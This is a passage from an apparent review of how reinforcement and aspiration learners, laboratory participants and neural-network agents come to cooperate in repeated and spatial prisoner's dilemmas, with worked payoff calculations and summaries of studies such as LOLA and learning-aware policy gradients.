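Liu and colleagues kept the aspiration fixed, but Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, let each player's aspiration move 1% of the way towards its latest payoff in every round. They ran each simulation 20 times, for 100,000 rounds on a 100-by-100 lattice. With a starting aspiration of 0.4 per neighbour and T = 1.2, cooperation was about 70% when the aspiration was fixed and almost disappeared when it could move.

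Defectors gained ground first, and by round 10 the remaining cooperators had formed clusters. These clusters expanded until about round 100, when cooperation peaked. By round 200 defectors were invading the clusters, and they later took over nearly the whole lattice.

The timing follows from the rate at which aspirations rise. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 in every round. If it starts with a total aspiration of 1.6, its aspiration after *t* rounds is

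4 − 2.4 × 0.99ᵗ,

which passes 3 after 88 rounds. From then on, a single defecting neighbour is enough to make this player dissatisfied, because it cuts the payoff to 3. The cluster has become fragile through its own success, and one defection can set off others. Shi and colleagues found that cooperators were sure to survive only if they made up more than 99% of the population at the start.

A larger temptation T could help cooperation. With T above 1.6, more than 20% of players were still cooperating at the end. Defectors with one cooperating neighbour were then satisfied and stopped switching back and forth, so they no longer disturbed the aspirations of the players around them.

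The results at round 100 of this simulation wrongly suggest that cooperation is winning. Stopping early can lead to the opposite error with the slow Bush-Mosteller pairs, because they take a long time to reach cooperation.

### People on networks

The copying models predict that it matters a great deal who is connected to whom. Experiments with people gave this little support at first. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, cite seven experiments from 2007 to 2012 in which people played prisoner's dilemmas or similar games on networks. Whether the network was a lattice, a random network or one with a few highly connected players, its shape did not correlate with how much people cooperated. (Researchers have since put language models on such networks too.)

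In 2014 David Rand and colleagues found that a fixed network did increase cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio was larger than the number of neighbours. The ratio comes from the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost for each neighbour to give that neighbour a larger benefit. Earlier experiments had used lower ratios. Evolutionary theory had predicted the same condition, but it considered the chance that a whole population ends up cooperating, and laboratory groups hardly ever reach unanimity.

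Ezaki and Masuda asked whether learners who never look at their neighbours' payoffs would show the same pattern. They placed 100 Bush-Mosteller learners on a ring, each connected to its nearest neighbours on both sides. The learners kept their positions in one condition and changed places at random after every round in the other. They started with an 80% probability of cooperating, roughly as people do, and 5% of the time they made the opposite of their intended move.

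With two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, learners who kept their positions cooperated more than those who were reshuffled. With a ratio of 2 they did not. The payoffs for cooperating, averaged over the two neighbours, help to explain the difference:

| Cooperating neighbours | Benefit 6, cost 1 | Benefit 2, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 1 |
| One | 2 | 0 |
| None | −1 | −1 |

The aspiration level in this comparison was 1. At a ratio of 6, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to be satisfied, so two or three adjacent cooperators can keep each other cooperating. Reshuffling breaks up such groups. At a ratio of 2, even complete cooperation only matches the aspiration level, so it does not reinforce cooperating.

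Ezaki and Masuda also varied the aspiration and the error rate, and the result does not appear to be just a product of the chosen aspiration. At a ratio of 2, a fixed network made little difference anywhere in the range they tried. At a ratio of 6, it helped over a fairly large part of that range, though less as the number of neighbours rose. They conclude that a fixed network helps if and only if the ratio is large relative to the number of neighbours. Since they simulated only two ratios, their results show the direction of the effect but cannot confirm the exact threshold from the human experiment.

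Laboratory participants also cooperate more when they can cut links and form new ones. Cutting a link lets them punish a defector without punishing their other partners, which players on a fixed lattice cannot do.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Several of the network experiments found a pattern that researchers call moody conditional cooperation. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who defected pay little attention to what their neighbours did. When none of their neighbours cooperated, people are more likely to cooperate if they cooperated in the last round than if they defected.

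Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed that learners can produce conditional cooperation without observing anyone, even though it looks like a reaction to other people's moves. They put Bush-Mosteller learners on a 10-by-10 lattice with four neighbours each and payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A learner's payoff is its average over the four games, and the stimulus is tanh[β(payoff − *A*)], where *A* is the learner's aspiration level and β sets how strongly it reacts.

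With β = 0.4 and an aspiration of *A* = 0.5, a learner that cooperated with probability 0.5 earns 0 if no neighbour cooperated, and its probability falls to 0.40. If all four did, it earns 3 and its probability rises to 0.88. A learner that defected earns at least 1, which is more than its aspiration, so it always becomes less likely to cooperate. Most learners that defect already have a low probability of cooperating, so their neighbours' choices have little effect on it. A probability of 0.1, for example, falls to 0.08 if no neighbour cooperated and to 0.005 if all four did.

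The pattern appeared for aspirations between 0 and 1. It also appeared on random networks and in groups of five in which everyone played everyone else, so it does not depend on the lattice. It disappeared at an aspiration of 2, where learners are dissatisfied with mutual defection. This makes it harder to argue that learning explains how people come to cooperate, because the learners that resemble people in these experiments have aspirations low enough for mutual defection to satisfy them, and in the two-player model such learners can lock in to defection.

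The learners' cooperation also declined, falling from 50% to a lower level within about 20 rounds and then staying there, roughly as people's does in the experiments. The match is only in overall shape, since Ezaki and colleagues did not fit the model to individual participants. They also assumed that learners make the wrong move 20% of the time, so even a learner that always intended to defect would cooperate in a fifth of all rounds.

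### Q-learning with empty cells and movement

Q-learners on a full lattice cooperate very little. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether empty cells and movement change this. They used a 100 by 100 lattice with four neighbours per cell, and set the payoffs to R = 1 and P = S = 0. Each player had its own table of estimates and knew only its own last move. In the first set of simulations, α was 0.75, δ was 0.8 and the exploration rate was 0.02.

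Players cooperated more when they occupied fewer cells, and about half cooperated at a density of 10%. Mangold and colleagues recognize that this is weak cooperation, because many of those players had no neighbours and chose at random. At that density, a player has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance that all four neighbouring cells are empty.

On fuller lattices, some cooperation remained even as T approached 2, whereas fixed copying rules drive cooperators to extinction. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. The payoffs may also contribute, because P and S are both 0 and a player with only defecting neighbours therefore loses nothing by cooperating. In the running example, it would lose 1 per neighbour. The learning rate, 0.75, is also high. Ding and colleagues found that pairs sustained cooperation only at low rates, so a lattice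 of slower learners might behave differently.

Letting the players move to neighbouring empty cells made cooperation slightly less common. Mangold and colleagues then replaced the choice between cooperating and defecting with a choice between moving and copying the best-scoring neighbour, at T = 1.4 and an exploration rate of 0.15. Cooperation vanished at almost every density and speed of movement. The main exception was when players moved slowly and filled about 59% of the cells, the density at which occupied cells first connect across the whole lattice. Clusters of cooperators could then form and survive.

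Cooperators lasted much longer when movement was slower. In one pair of simulations at this density, defectors had taken over by step 110 when every attempted move into an empty cell succeeded, but clusters of cooperators remained at step 100,000 when only 1% of attempts succeeded.

Adding a third action, which left a player's strategy and position unchanged, allowed cooperation at densities where it had previously died out. Players who chose this action tended to surround those who copied others. They kept the copiers from seeing successful defectors, and they earned more by belonging to a cooperative cluster. So even though the players learn from their own payoffs which action to take, the clusters still depend on some of them copying others.

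In a related result described in the 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found that a lattice helps Q-learners cooperate only when the players interact and learn within overlapping local neighbourhoods. A cooperator in a cluster does well because of its neighbours, so its experience is of little use to a distant player. In other work covered by the review, adding random noise with occasional very large values to the payoffs raised cooperation, but Gaussian noise did not. In a model whose players used neural networks, raising δ, which makes players more patient, enlarged the clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

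### Final levels and waiting times

Most of these studies measure how much cooperation remains after a long run and leave out how long it took to appear:

| Study | Network | Cooperation found | Timing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak | 100 × 100 lattice | About 30% at T = 1.65 | No number of rounds for reaching 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 × 100 to 400 × 400 lattice | Up to nearly 100% | Final levels only |
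| Shi and colleagues | 100 × 100 lattice | Almost none at T = 1.2 | Peak near round 100, invasion by round 200 |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 10 × 10 lattice | Below the starting 50% | Decline over about 20 rounds |
| Ezaki and Masuda | Ring of 100 | More on a fixed ring at a ratio of 6 | Levels over the first 50 rounds |
| Mangold and colleagues | 100 × 100 lattice with empty cells | Depends on density and movement | Final levels, and a collapse by step 110 |

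These studies report timings most clearly for the breakdown of cooperation. None reports how many rounds learners on a network typically take to reach lasting cooperation, and none compares them with strategic players. The studies therefore cannot show that such learners are slower than strategic players, or by how much.

One study, *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2024), does compare how fast cooperation settles with the level it reaches. It varies how far a network departs from a regular lattice towards a random one. When the temptation to defect was intermediate, cooperators did best in networks close to a lattice, where they could form tight clusters. The networks with the most cooperation were not quite the ones that settled fastest, so a designer who wanted both would have to compromise.

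## People and algorithms in the same repeated games, 2011 to 2026

Researchers have measured the behaviour of people in laboratory experiments more closely than that of any other partially rational players. These people know the payoffs and can think ahead, but they make errors and change how they play with experience. Economists have recorded hundreds of thousands of their choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and have also run Q-learners in the same games, which allows a direct comparison between the two.

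### Many games in one session

An experiment must give people a reason to care about later rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) ended games at random, with probability δ of another round after each round. When a game ended, each participant started a new one with a different partner. Dal Bó also ran sessions with a fixed number of rounds as a control.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of design with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. The instructions gave the payoffs, labelled the two moves A and B rather than cooperation and defection, and compared a δ of 0.95 to rolling a twenty-sided die after each round and stopping on a 20. Participants answered a short quiz, then played up to 15 games in about two hours, so they could learn about a partner during a game and, across games, about how people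 in general respond.

### Cooperating with a stranger

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the running example when δ is at least 1/3, but this assumes that each player is certain the other also uses grim trigger. A participant facing a stranger has no such certainty. Suppose the stranger either uses grim trigger or always defects. The player's total payoffs are then:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
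|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Grim trigger is risk dominant over permanent defection if it is the better choice when the two types of stranger are equally likely. At the threshold the two rows have the same sum, so the condition is

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The terms in δP cancel, which leaves (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

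δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

In the running example, this threshold is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. The payoff S now matters because a player who is unsure of the other must consider the risk of cooperating alone. If S fell from 0 to −2, grim trigger could still sustain cooperation at δ = 1/3 or above, but it would be risk dominant only at δ = 2/3 or above.

The same table shows that, in the running example, grim trigger is at least as good as permanent defection when the probability that the other player uses it is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This minimum is 75% at δ = 0.4 and about 5.6% at δ = 0.9. Economists call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting.

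### What people did in 161 sessions

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from many such experiments in their survey. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, took 103 sessions from that collection and added 58 later ones. Together, 2,612 people made 232,298 choices, or about 89 each. Cooperation depended strongly on where δ lay relative to the two thresholds:

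| Value of δ | Range in the running example | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation | Below 1/3 | 20 | 10.5% |
| High enough to sustain it, but not risk dominant | 1/3 to 1/2 | 28 | 18.6% |
| Risk dominant | Above 1/2 | 113 | 53.6% |

Passing the first threshold made little difference to cooperation. Most of the increase came when cooperation became risk dominant, though even then people defected in almost half of their choices.

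Experience widened these differences. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation declined with experience and settled at a low level in games where no equilibrium supports it. In the pooled data, the share of people who opened a game with cooperation fell over a session when δ was below the risk-dominance threshold. The share stayed near 50% when δ was up to 0.15 above the threshold and rose only when δ was higher still (above 0.65 in the running example).

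According to Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, the 2011 experiments showed no apparent effect of δ in people's first game but a substantial effect in later ones. A fully strategic player would use the announced value of δ from the start, but these participants seem to have learned what it meant by playing.

Within a game, the previous round largely determined what people did next:

| Last round (own move first) | Chance of cooperating next |
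|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 96.6% |
| Cooperated, other defected | 30.6% |
| Defected, other cooperated | 33.2% |
| Both defected | 5.2% |

If two people chose independently at these rates after mutual defection, both would cooperate in only about one round in 370. Pairs therefore tended to continue the pattern they started with, and people had a much better chance of cooperating with a new partner than of restoring cooperation with the old one.

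### Learning how to open a game

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a learning model on this pattern. Its players have fixed chances of cooperating after each outcome, close to those above, and learn only how to open a game. The probability of opening with cooperation is

1 / (1 + exp(−(−0.268 + 1.291*m* + *e*))),

where *m* is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold and *e* is the player's experience, which starts at 0. If the player opened with cooperation, *e* rises by 0.182 times the total payoff from that game. If the player opened with defection, *e* falls by the same multiple. The model uses the rescaled payoffs described earlier, with R at 1 and P at 0, so T becomes 1.5 and S becomes −0.5 in the running example.

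The next table applies these estimates to a player's first game in the running example, assuming the game lasts its expected number of rounds.

| What happened in the first game | Chance of opening the second with cooperation, δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 89% | 52% |
| The player cooperated, the other defected, then both defected | 54% | 41% |
| The player defected, the other cooperated, then both defected | 49% | 37% |
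| Both defected throughout | 56% | 43% |

Mutual defection is worth 0, so the last row also gives the chance before any experience. At δ = 0.9, one successful game raises the chance by 33 percentage points, and one betrayal lowers it by only 2. At δ = 0.5, a game lasts two rounds on average, and a success is worth much less. The model thus helps explain why people cooperate more after a game that lasted longer than expected.

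The rule is related to the Bush-Mosteller model, with an aspiration equal to the payoff from mutual defection. But these players reinforce only their opening move, based on everything that follows from it, including the partner's responses. They can learn that cooperation brings higher payoffs without working out why.

The model predicted a session's average cooperation with 73% less squared error than a constant guess when its parameters were estimated from other sessions. The best of several machine-learning methods reduced the error by 72%, which was not significantly different. The model's advantage was larger for kinds of game absent from the data used to fit it. Allowing players to learn after every outcome did not improve the predictions. A model in which players form beliefs about how many others use tit for tat, and respond to those beliefs, reduced the error by only 63%. These results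 are good evidence that learning between games drives average cooperation, but much weaker evidence about how any one person decides.

The model also gives predictions for sessions far longer than any laboratory could run. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 players for 10,000 games under the conditions of the 2011 experiments. Three of the six cases show how the results vary:

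| δ minus the risk-dominance threshold | Median cooperation after 10,000 games | Middle 90% of simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 1% | 0% to 5% |
| 0.11 | 40% | 0% to 79% |
| 0.36 | 80% | 54% to 100% |

More time does not always lead to cooperation. In the middle case, identical players can end up cooperating almost never or most of the time, depending on whom they meet and how long their early games last. When the simulations used 1,000 players and gave every game its expected length, cooperation ranged only from 44% to 49%. An experiment with only a few sessions in the middle case could easily give a misleading result.

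These are long extrapolations, since people played between 6 and 65 games in 90% of the real sessions. When fitted to the first halves of sessions, the model predicted the second halves of other sessions better than the alternatives did. That supports using it for sessions about twice as long as the data it was fitted to, but 10,000 games is more than 150 times as many as 65.

### Schaefer's frontier

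Maximilian Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tests whether the conditions that favour cooperation between people also favour it between Q-learners. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate, with both rates ranging from 0.01 to 0.1. For each combination, 100 pairs of learners each played a million rounds, with the previous round as input.

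Schaefer's explanation starts from an imaginary population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, and the more successful strategy spreads. If *c* is the basin size defined above, grim trigger spreads when its share exceeds *c* and dies out when its share is lower. Risk dominance asks only whether *c* is below one half. Schaefer also measures how strongly the population moves in each direction. Apart from a common factor, the two forces are

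- towards cooperation, the integral of x(1 − x)(x − c) from c to 1
- towards defection, the integral of x(1 − x)(c − x) from 0 to c.

Cooperative strategies begin to appear when the first divided by the second reaches δ/(1 − δ) times a correction for the learning and exploration rates. Schaefer estimated this correction from the simulations and did not derive the threshold from the Q-learning rule.

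Without the correction, the frontier in the running example lies at δ = 1/2, where grim trigger becomes risk dominant. With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ. At δ = 0.9, risk dominance requires only that *c* be below 50%, but Schaefer's frontier requires *c* to be below about 31%.

He then compared the learners with people in 24 combinations of payoffs and δ from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. The correlation between the two stayed above 0.8 and peaked when people had played about seven games. The frontier and risk dominance led to different predictions in only one combination. Fewer than half the people cooperated there, as the frontier implied, but one case is not enough to show which measure is better.

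The correlation shows that people and Q-learners tend to cooperate in the same games, but not that they cooperate equally often, since it would be just as high if people cooperated twice as much in every game. Schaefer also measured cooperation differently for the two groups. For people, he used the share who cooperated in the first round. For learners, he used the share of pairs with cooperative strategies. That category includes pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection but excludes pairs that use grim trigger.

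### How often each side cooperates

Kasberger and colleagues directly compared how much people and algorithms cooperate. In the June 2026 version of their study, T is 50, P is 25 and S is 12, while R and δ vary across 12 games. Their human data combine earlier experiments with their own, which cover the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40.

The main Q-learners see the previous round and have a learning rate of 0.15 and an exploration rate that declines from near 1 towards 0. Each pair trains together and then plays 1,000 rounds with its final strategies. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with people first and Q-learners second.

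| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the learners in all 12 games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where grim trigger is risk dominant. People cooperated in 60% of their moves in that game, while the learners hardly cooperated. If anything, the comparison favours the learners, because the human averages include people's early games and the learners' averages begin after training.

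With 50 times as many exploratory visits to each entry in the table of estimates, learners cooperated slightly more than people in the most favourable games. They cooperated about 85% of the time at δ = 0.95 and R = 40, and 91% at R = 48. But at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, the extra exploration reduced their cooperation from 39% to about 20%.

More learners also ended up always defecting when the learning rate was low. In the four games with high δ and R, about 70% did so at α = 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Ding and colleagues found that low rates helped, but their learners never stopped exploring. Here exploration fades, perhaps before a slow learner has moved far enough from its starting estimates.

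### Different ways of cooperating

People and Q-learners also used different strategies. In the four games with high δ and R, tit for tat, grim trigger and their variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. Q-learners almost never learned grim trigger when they kept the same partner. Many learned either win-stay, lose-shift or what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected.

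Two players who use win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, like the learners in the earlier hand calculation before they settled. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64% of learners ended with this strategy, which is the main reason cooperation reached only 60%.

The strategy is not an equilibrium, but the incentive to abandon it can be tiny. Suppose both players have just defected. A player who defects again, instead of cooperating as the strategy requires, earns 50 rather than 48. Both players defect in the next round either way, so later play is unchanged. The deviation adds 2 points to a discounted total of about 736, a gain that a learner can easily miss. At R = 32 the same deviation would gain 18 points, and the strategy was rare.

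The learners' strategies depended on how the experiment matched them. The win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared when ten learners changed partners between games, as people do in the laboratory, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Cooperation also fell below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. Making the conditions more like those of the human experiment therefore widened the gap between learners and people.

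### A hundred rounds and a training run

In the new laboratory sessions, 240 people made 43,950 choices, or about 183 each. The Q-learners trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion. Neither the choices per person nor the training rounds measure time to cooperation, because the first depends on how long the session lasted and the second on the researchers' stopping rule. The ratio between them, more than half a million, therefore doesn't show how much faster people learn to cooperate.

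Kasberger and colleagues chose that rule to suit their slowest learners and deliberately left out the path towards the final strategies. Elsewhere they say training lasts hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is inconsistent with a minimum of 100 million. The exploration schedule gives a better idea of when most of the learning happens. With the main settings, a learner makes random choices in about 1,900 rounds, and after round 20,000 it has only about a 6% chance of ever making another. Its estimates can still change after that, so these figures don't show how long learners take to reach cooperation either.

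The two sides also start with very different knowledge. The participants had read the payoffs and the value of δ, and they had a lifetime of experience with other people. A Q-learner starts with eight arbitrary numbers and must discover even what mutual cooperation pays. Human cooperation in the four new games shows how much this matters:

| Game | First game of the session | Last game of the session |
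|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, R = 40 | 73% | 86% |
| δ = 0.9, R = 48 | 73% | 99% |
| δ = 0.95, R = 40 | 69% | 93% |
| δ = 0.95, R = 48 | 68% | 93% |

Most of this cooperation was present in the first game, so people cannot have learned it from earlier games in the session. During the session they learned at most the rise of 13 to 26 percentage points that followed. A Q-learner's rounds, counted from its arbitrary starting point, include all of its training, but people's laboratory rounds leave out most of theirs.

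A fairer test of learning speed would make what people and Q-learners know at the start more similar. Researchers could hide the payoffs from people, or start Q-learners with estimates learned in similar games, and then count the additional rounds each side needs to meet the same criterion for lasting cooperation. Neither Schaefer nor Kasberger and colleagues ran such a test. Their results show that people usually reach more cooperation within a short session than these Q-learners do after long training, but they don't separate the effect of learning faster from the effect of knowing more at the start.

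## Neural-network agents trained by reinforcement, 2017 to 2026

A Q-learner's table needs an entry for every action in every situation, which becomes impractical when the situation is a long history, a screen of pixels or a conversation. A neural network can replace the table. Its weights determine how likely the agent is to take each action, and training adjusts them. Many researchers use policy gradients, which change the weights in the direction that raises the agent's expected payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this training usually leads two selfish agents to mutual defection, and since 2017 researchers have looked for training methods that avoid it.

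### One policy-gradient step

The simplest policy is a single probability of cooperating, *p*. If the other agent cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff from one round of the running example is

3pq + 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q.

Raising *p* always lowers the agent's own payoff. Raising *q* by the same amount would increase that payoff by three times as much, but the agent doesn't control *q*.

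A policy-gradient learner discovers this slope by sampling. It stores a number θ, from which p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and after each round it changes θ by

α · (payoff − baseline) · (slope of the log-probability of its action).

The baseline is usually an estimate of the average payoff, and the slope is 1 − *p* for cooperating and −*p* for defecting. With both agents at 0.5, the average payoff is 2. If α = 1, the four equally likely outcomes have these effects:

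| Own move, other's move | Payoff − 2 | Slope | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The average change is −0.25, which takes *p* from 0.5 to 0.44. The other agent makes the same calculation, so both cooperate less.

At this starting point, the changes have the same signs and proportions as those of a Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration of 2. But the baseline falls with the agents' payoffs, so the payoff from mutual defection is soon no longer below it. Researchers also average over many games before each update. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used batches of 4,000. This averaging removes the lucky runs that let fast Bush-Mosteller learners escape.

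Agents that see the last round could learn to reciprocate. Suppose that cooperating rather than defecting raises the probability that the other agent cooperates in the next round by *r*. Cooperating then lowers the current payoff by 1 and raises the next round's expected payoff by 3*r*, so it is worthwhile if *r* exceeds 1/(3δ), or 0.35 at δ = 0.95. Tit for tat has *r* = 1, so cooperating with it is worthwhile when δ exceeds the familiar threshold of 1/3. Agents with random starting policies have an average *r* of zero, so their first updates usually favour defection. As they defect more, they have fewer chances to learn what follows cooperation.

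### Defection under favourable conditions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested policy-gradient learners in conditions that should have helped them cooperate. Each agent saw only the last round, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. Each round had a 5% chance of being the last, so δ was 0.95. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. The researchers varied the temptation payoff T and set the loss from cooperating alone to 1.5 times T.

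When the temptation payoff T is 2, for example, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5 and is risk dominant if δ is at least 0.8. People often cooperate in such games. The learners cooperated reliably only when T was 0.5. This is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, so the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

To fix this, they trained two policies and had the agent switch between them. One maximizes the agent's own reward and the other maximizes the sum of both agents' rewards. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and uses simulated games to estimate how much its partner gains by departing from that policy. Once the total gain passes a threshold, the agent uses the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, and a round of mutual defection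 gives the partner 2 less than mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough when δ is high.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board. An agent gets a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. The table gives each agent's average total.

| Agent | Against a cooperative agent | Against a selfish agent | Against a switching agent |
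|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Switching | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Against a switching agent, cooperating earned about twice as much as selfish play. A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed switching agent, but to exploit a purely cooperative one. Training in Coins took 40,000 games averaging 500 steps each, or about 20 million steps.

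The results show that a good partner can make cooperation worth learning, but they don't show selfish agents discovering reciprocity, because Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote it into the switching rule and trained the cooperative policy on joint rewards. Foerster and colleagues made this objection and looked for a learning rule from which reciprocity would emerge.

### Allowing for the other agent's next update

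Their method, LOLA, trains an agent to do well after the other agent has taken its next learning step. Suppose each agent has one parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs. Agent 1 has learning rate α and assumes that agent 2 has learning rate η. Its update is

change in θ₁ = α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameter rises, and the mixed derivative measures how much agent 1 can change agent 2's incentive to raise that parameter. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that the method treats agent 2's learning step as a function of agent 1's parameters.

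If neither agent remembers the last round in the running example, the extra term is zero. Agent 2's payoff is then 1 − *q* + 3*p*, so its incentive to defect is the same whatever agent 1 does. But suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *x* after agent 2 cooperates and *y* after agent 2 defects, while agent 2 always cooperates with probability *q*. Over a long game their average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − [qx + (1 − q)y] + 3q

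V₂ = 1 − q + 3[qx + (1 − q)y].

All three probabilities start at 0.5. The ordinary gradient lowers both *x* and *y*. The extra term raises *x* and lowers *y*, because both changes make cooperation more attractive to agent 2:

- change in x = α(−0.5 + 9η)
- change in y = α(−0.5 − 9η)

With α = η = 0.1, *x* rises to 0.54 and *y* falls to 0.36, a move towards tit for tat. After a second step, the gap between them exceeds 1/3, and agent 2 now gains by cooperating more.

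Foerster and colleagues ran each method 50 times with δ = 0.96. Mutual cooperation paid −1 per round and mutual defection −2.

| Learning method | Agents playing tit for tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary, sampled games | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled games | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Reward is the clearer measure, and it shows that LOLA pairs were close to full cooperation by the end of training. The 20% figures can't mean that a fifth of the ordinary pairs cooperated throughout, because the average reward across all ordinary pairs would then have been about −1.8.

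Against a LOLA agent, an agent also did better for itself by using LOLA, earning −1.04 where an ordinary learner earned −1.54. A more elaborate version that assumed its partner was using LOLA earned no more. In Coins, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took any coin they could.

### What LOLA has to assume

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, which a competitor would normally keep private. Foerster and colleagues therefore also had each agent estimate the other's policy from its moves. With these estimates, the share of coins that agents picked up in their own colour in the Coins game fell from about 80% to about 60%. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes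 it impractical for language models.

LOLA's assumption about how the other agent learns can also be wrong, because each LOLA agent treats its partner as an ordinary learner even when the partner is using LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA can also push agents away from a stable point where ordinary learning would have settled. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces this to agents that press ahead because they expect the other to give way. Its remedy, according to *LOQA* (2024), is to mix LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

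### How extortion can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to see the other agent's parameters. Its agents observe an ordinary learner updating its policy over a series of games, and they learn which behaviour shifts that policy to their advantage. Against ordinary learners, they learned strategies close to the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

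In the running example, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that cooperates with probability *q* earns 1 + 8*q*/7 per round on average, so an ordinary learner does best by always cooperating. It then earns 2.14 per round, while the extorting agent earns 3.29.

Two agents using this strategy against each other end up defecting, but each now has a partner that rewards cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises the other's probability of cooperating in the next round by 5/7, which is worth about 2.14. Ordinary gradient steps therefore push both agents towards cooperation. In the experiments, pairs that had learned to extort became cooperative in this way.

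Agents trained only against other learning-aware agents did not escape defection, because they never saw a partner learn. Agents trained in groups that also included ordinary learners did escape it, even when they began with about a 1% chance of cooperating. The ordinary learners made it profitable to abandon constant defection, and the other learning-aware agents made extortion unprofitable.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead imagines a partner that still resembles the actual one, which resists extortion. When agents looked 20 steps ahead, they imagined partners that were much easier to extort, so both tried to extort each other and earned little. A longer horizon helps the strategic players considered earlier, but it reduced cooperation here because the agents' predictions about their partners were mistaken.

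In a larger experiment with recurrent networks, which can process long histories, ordinary learners made up 75% of the opponents. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other and extorted the ordinary learners. Training ran for 3,000 updates, or about 1.2 billion rounds per agent at the batch sizes used, but cooperation may have appeared well before the end. The same networks defected when trained with M-FOS, an earlier update rule that gives too much weight to payoffs in the current game compared with later ones.

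### Working out who the other player is

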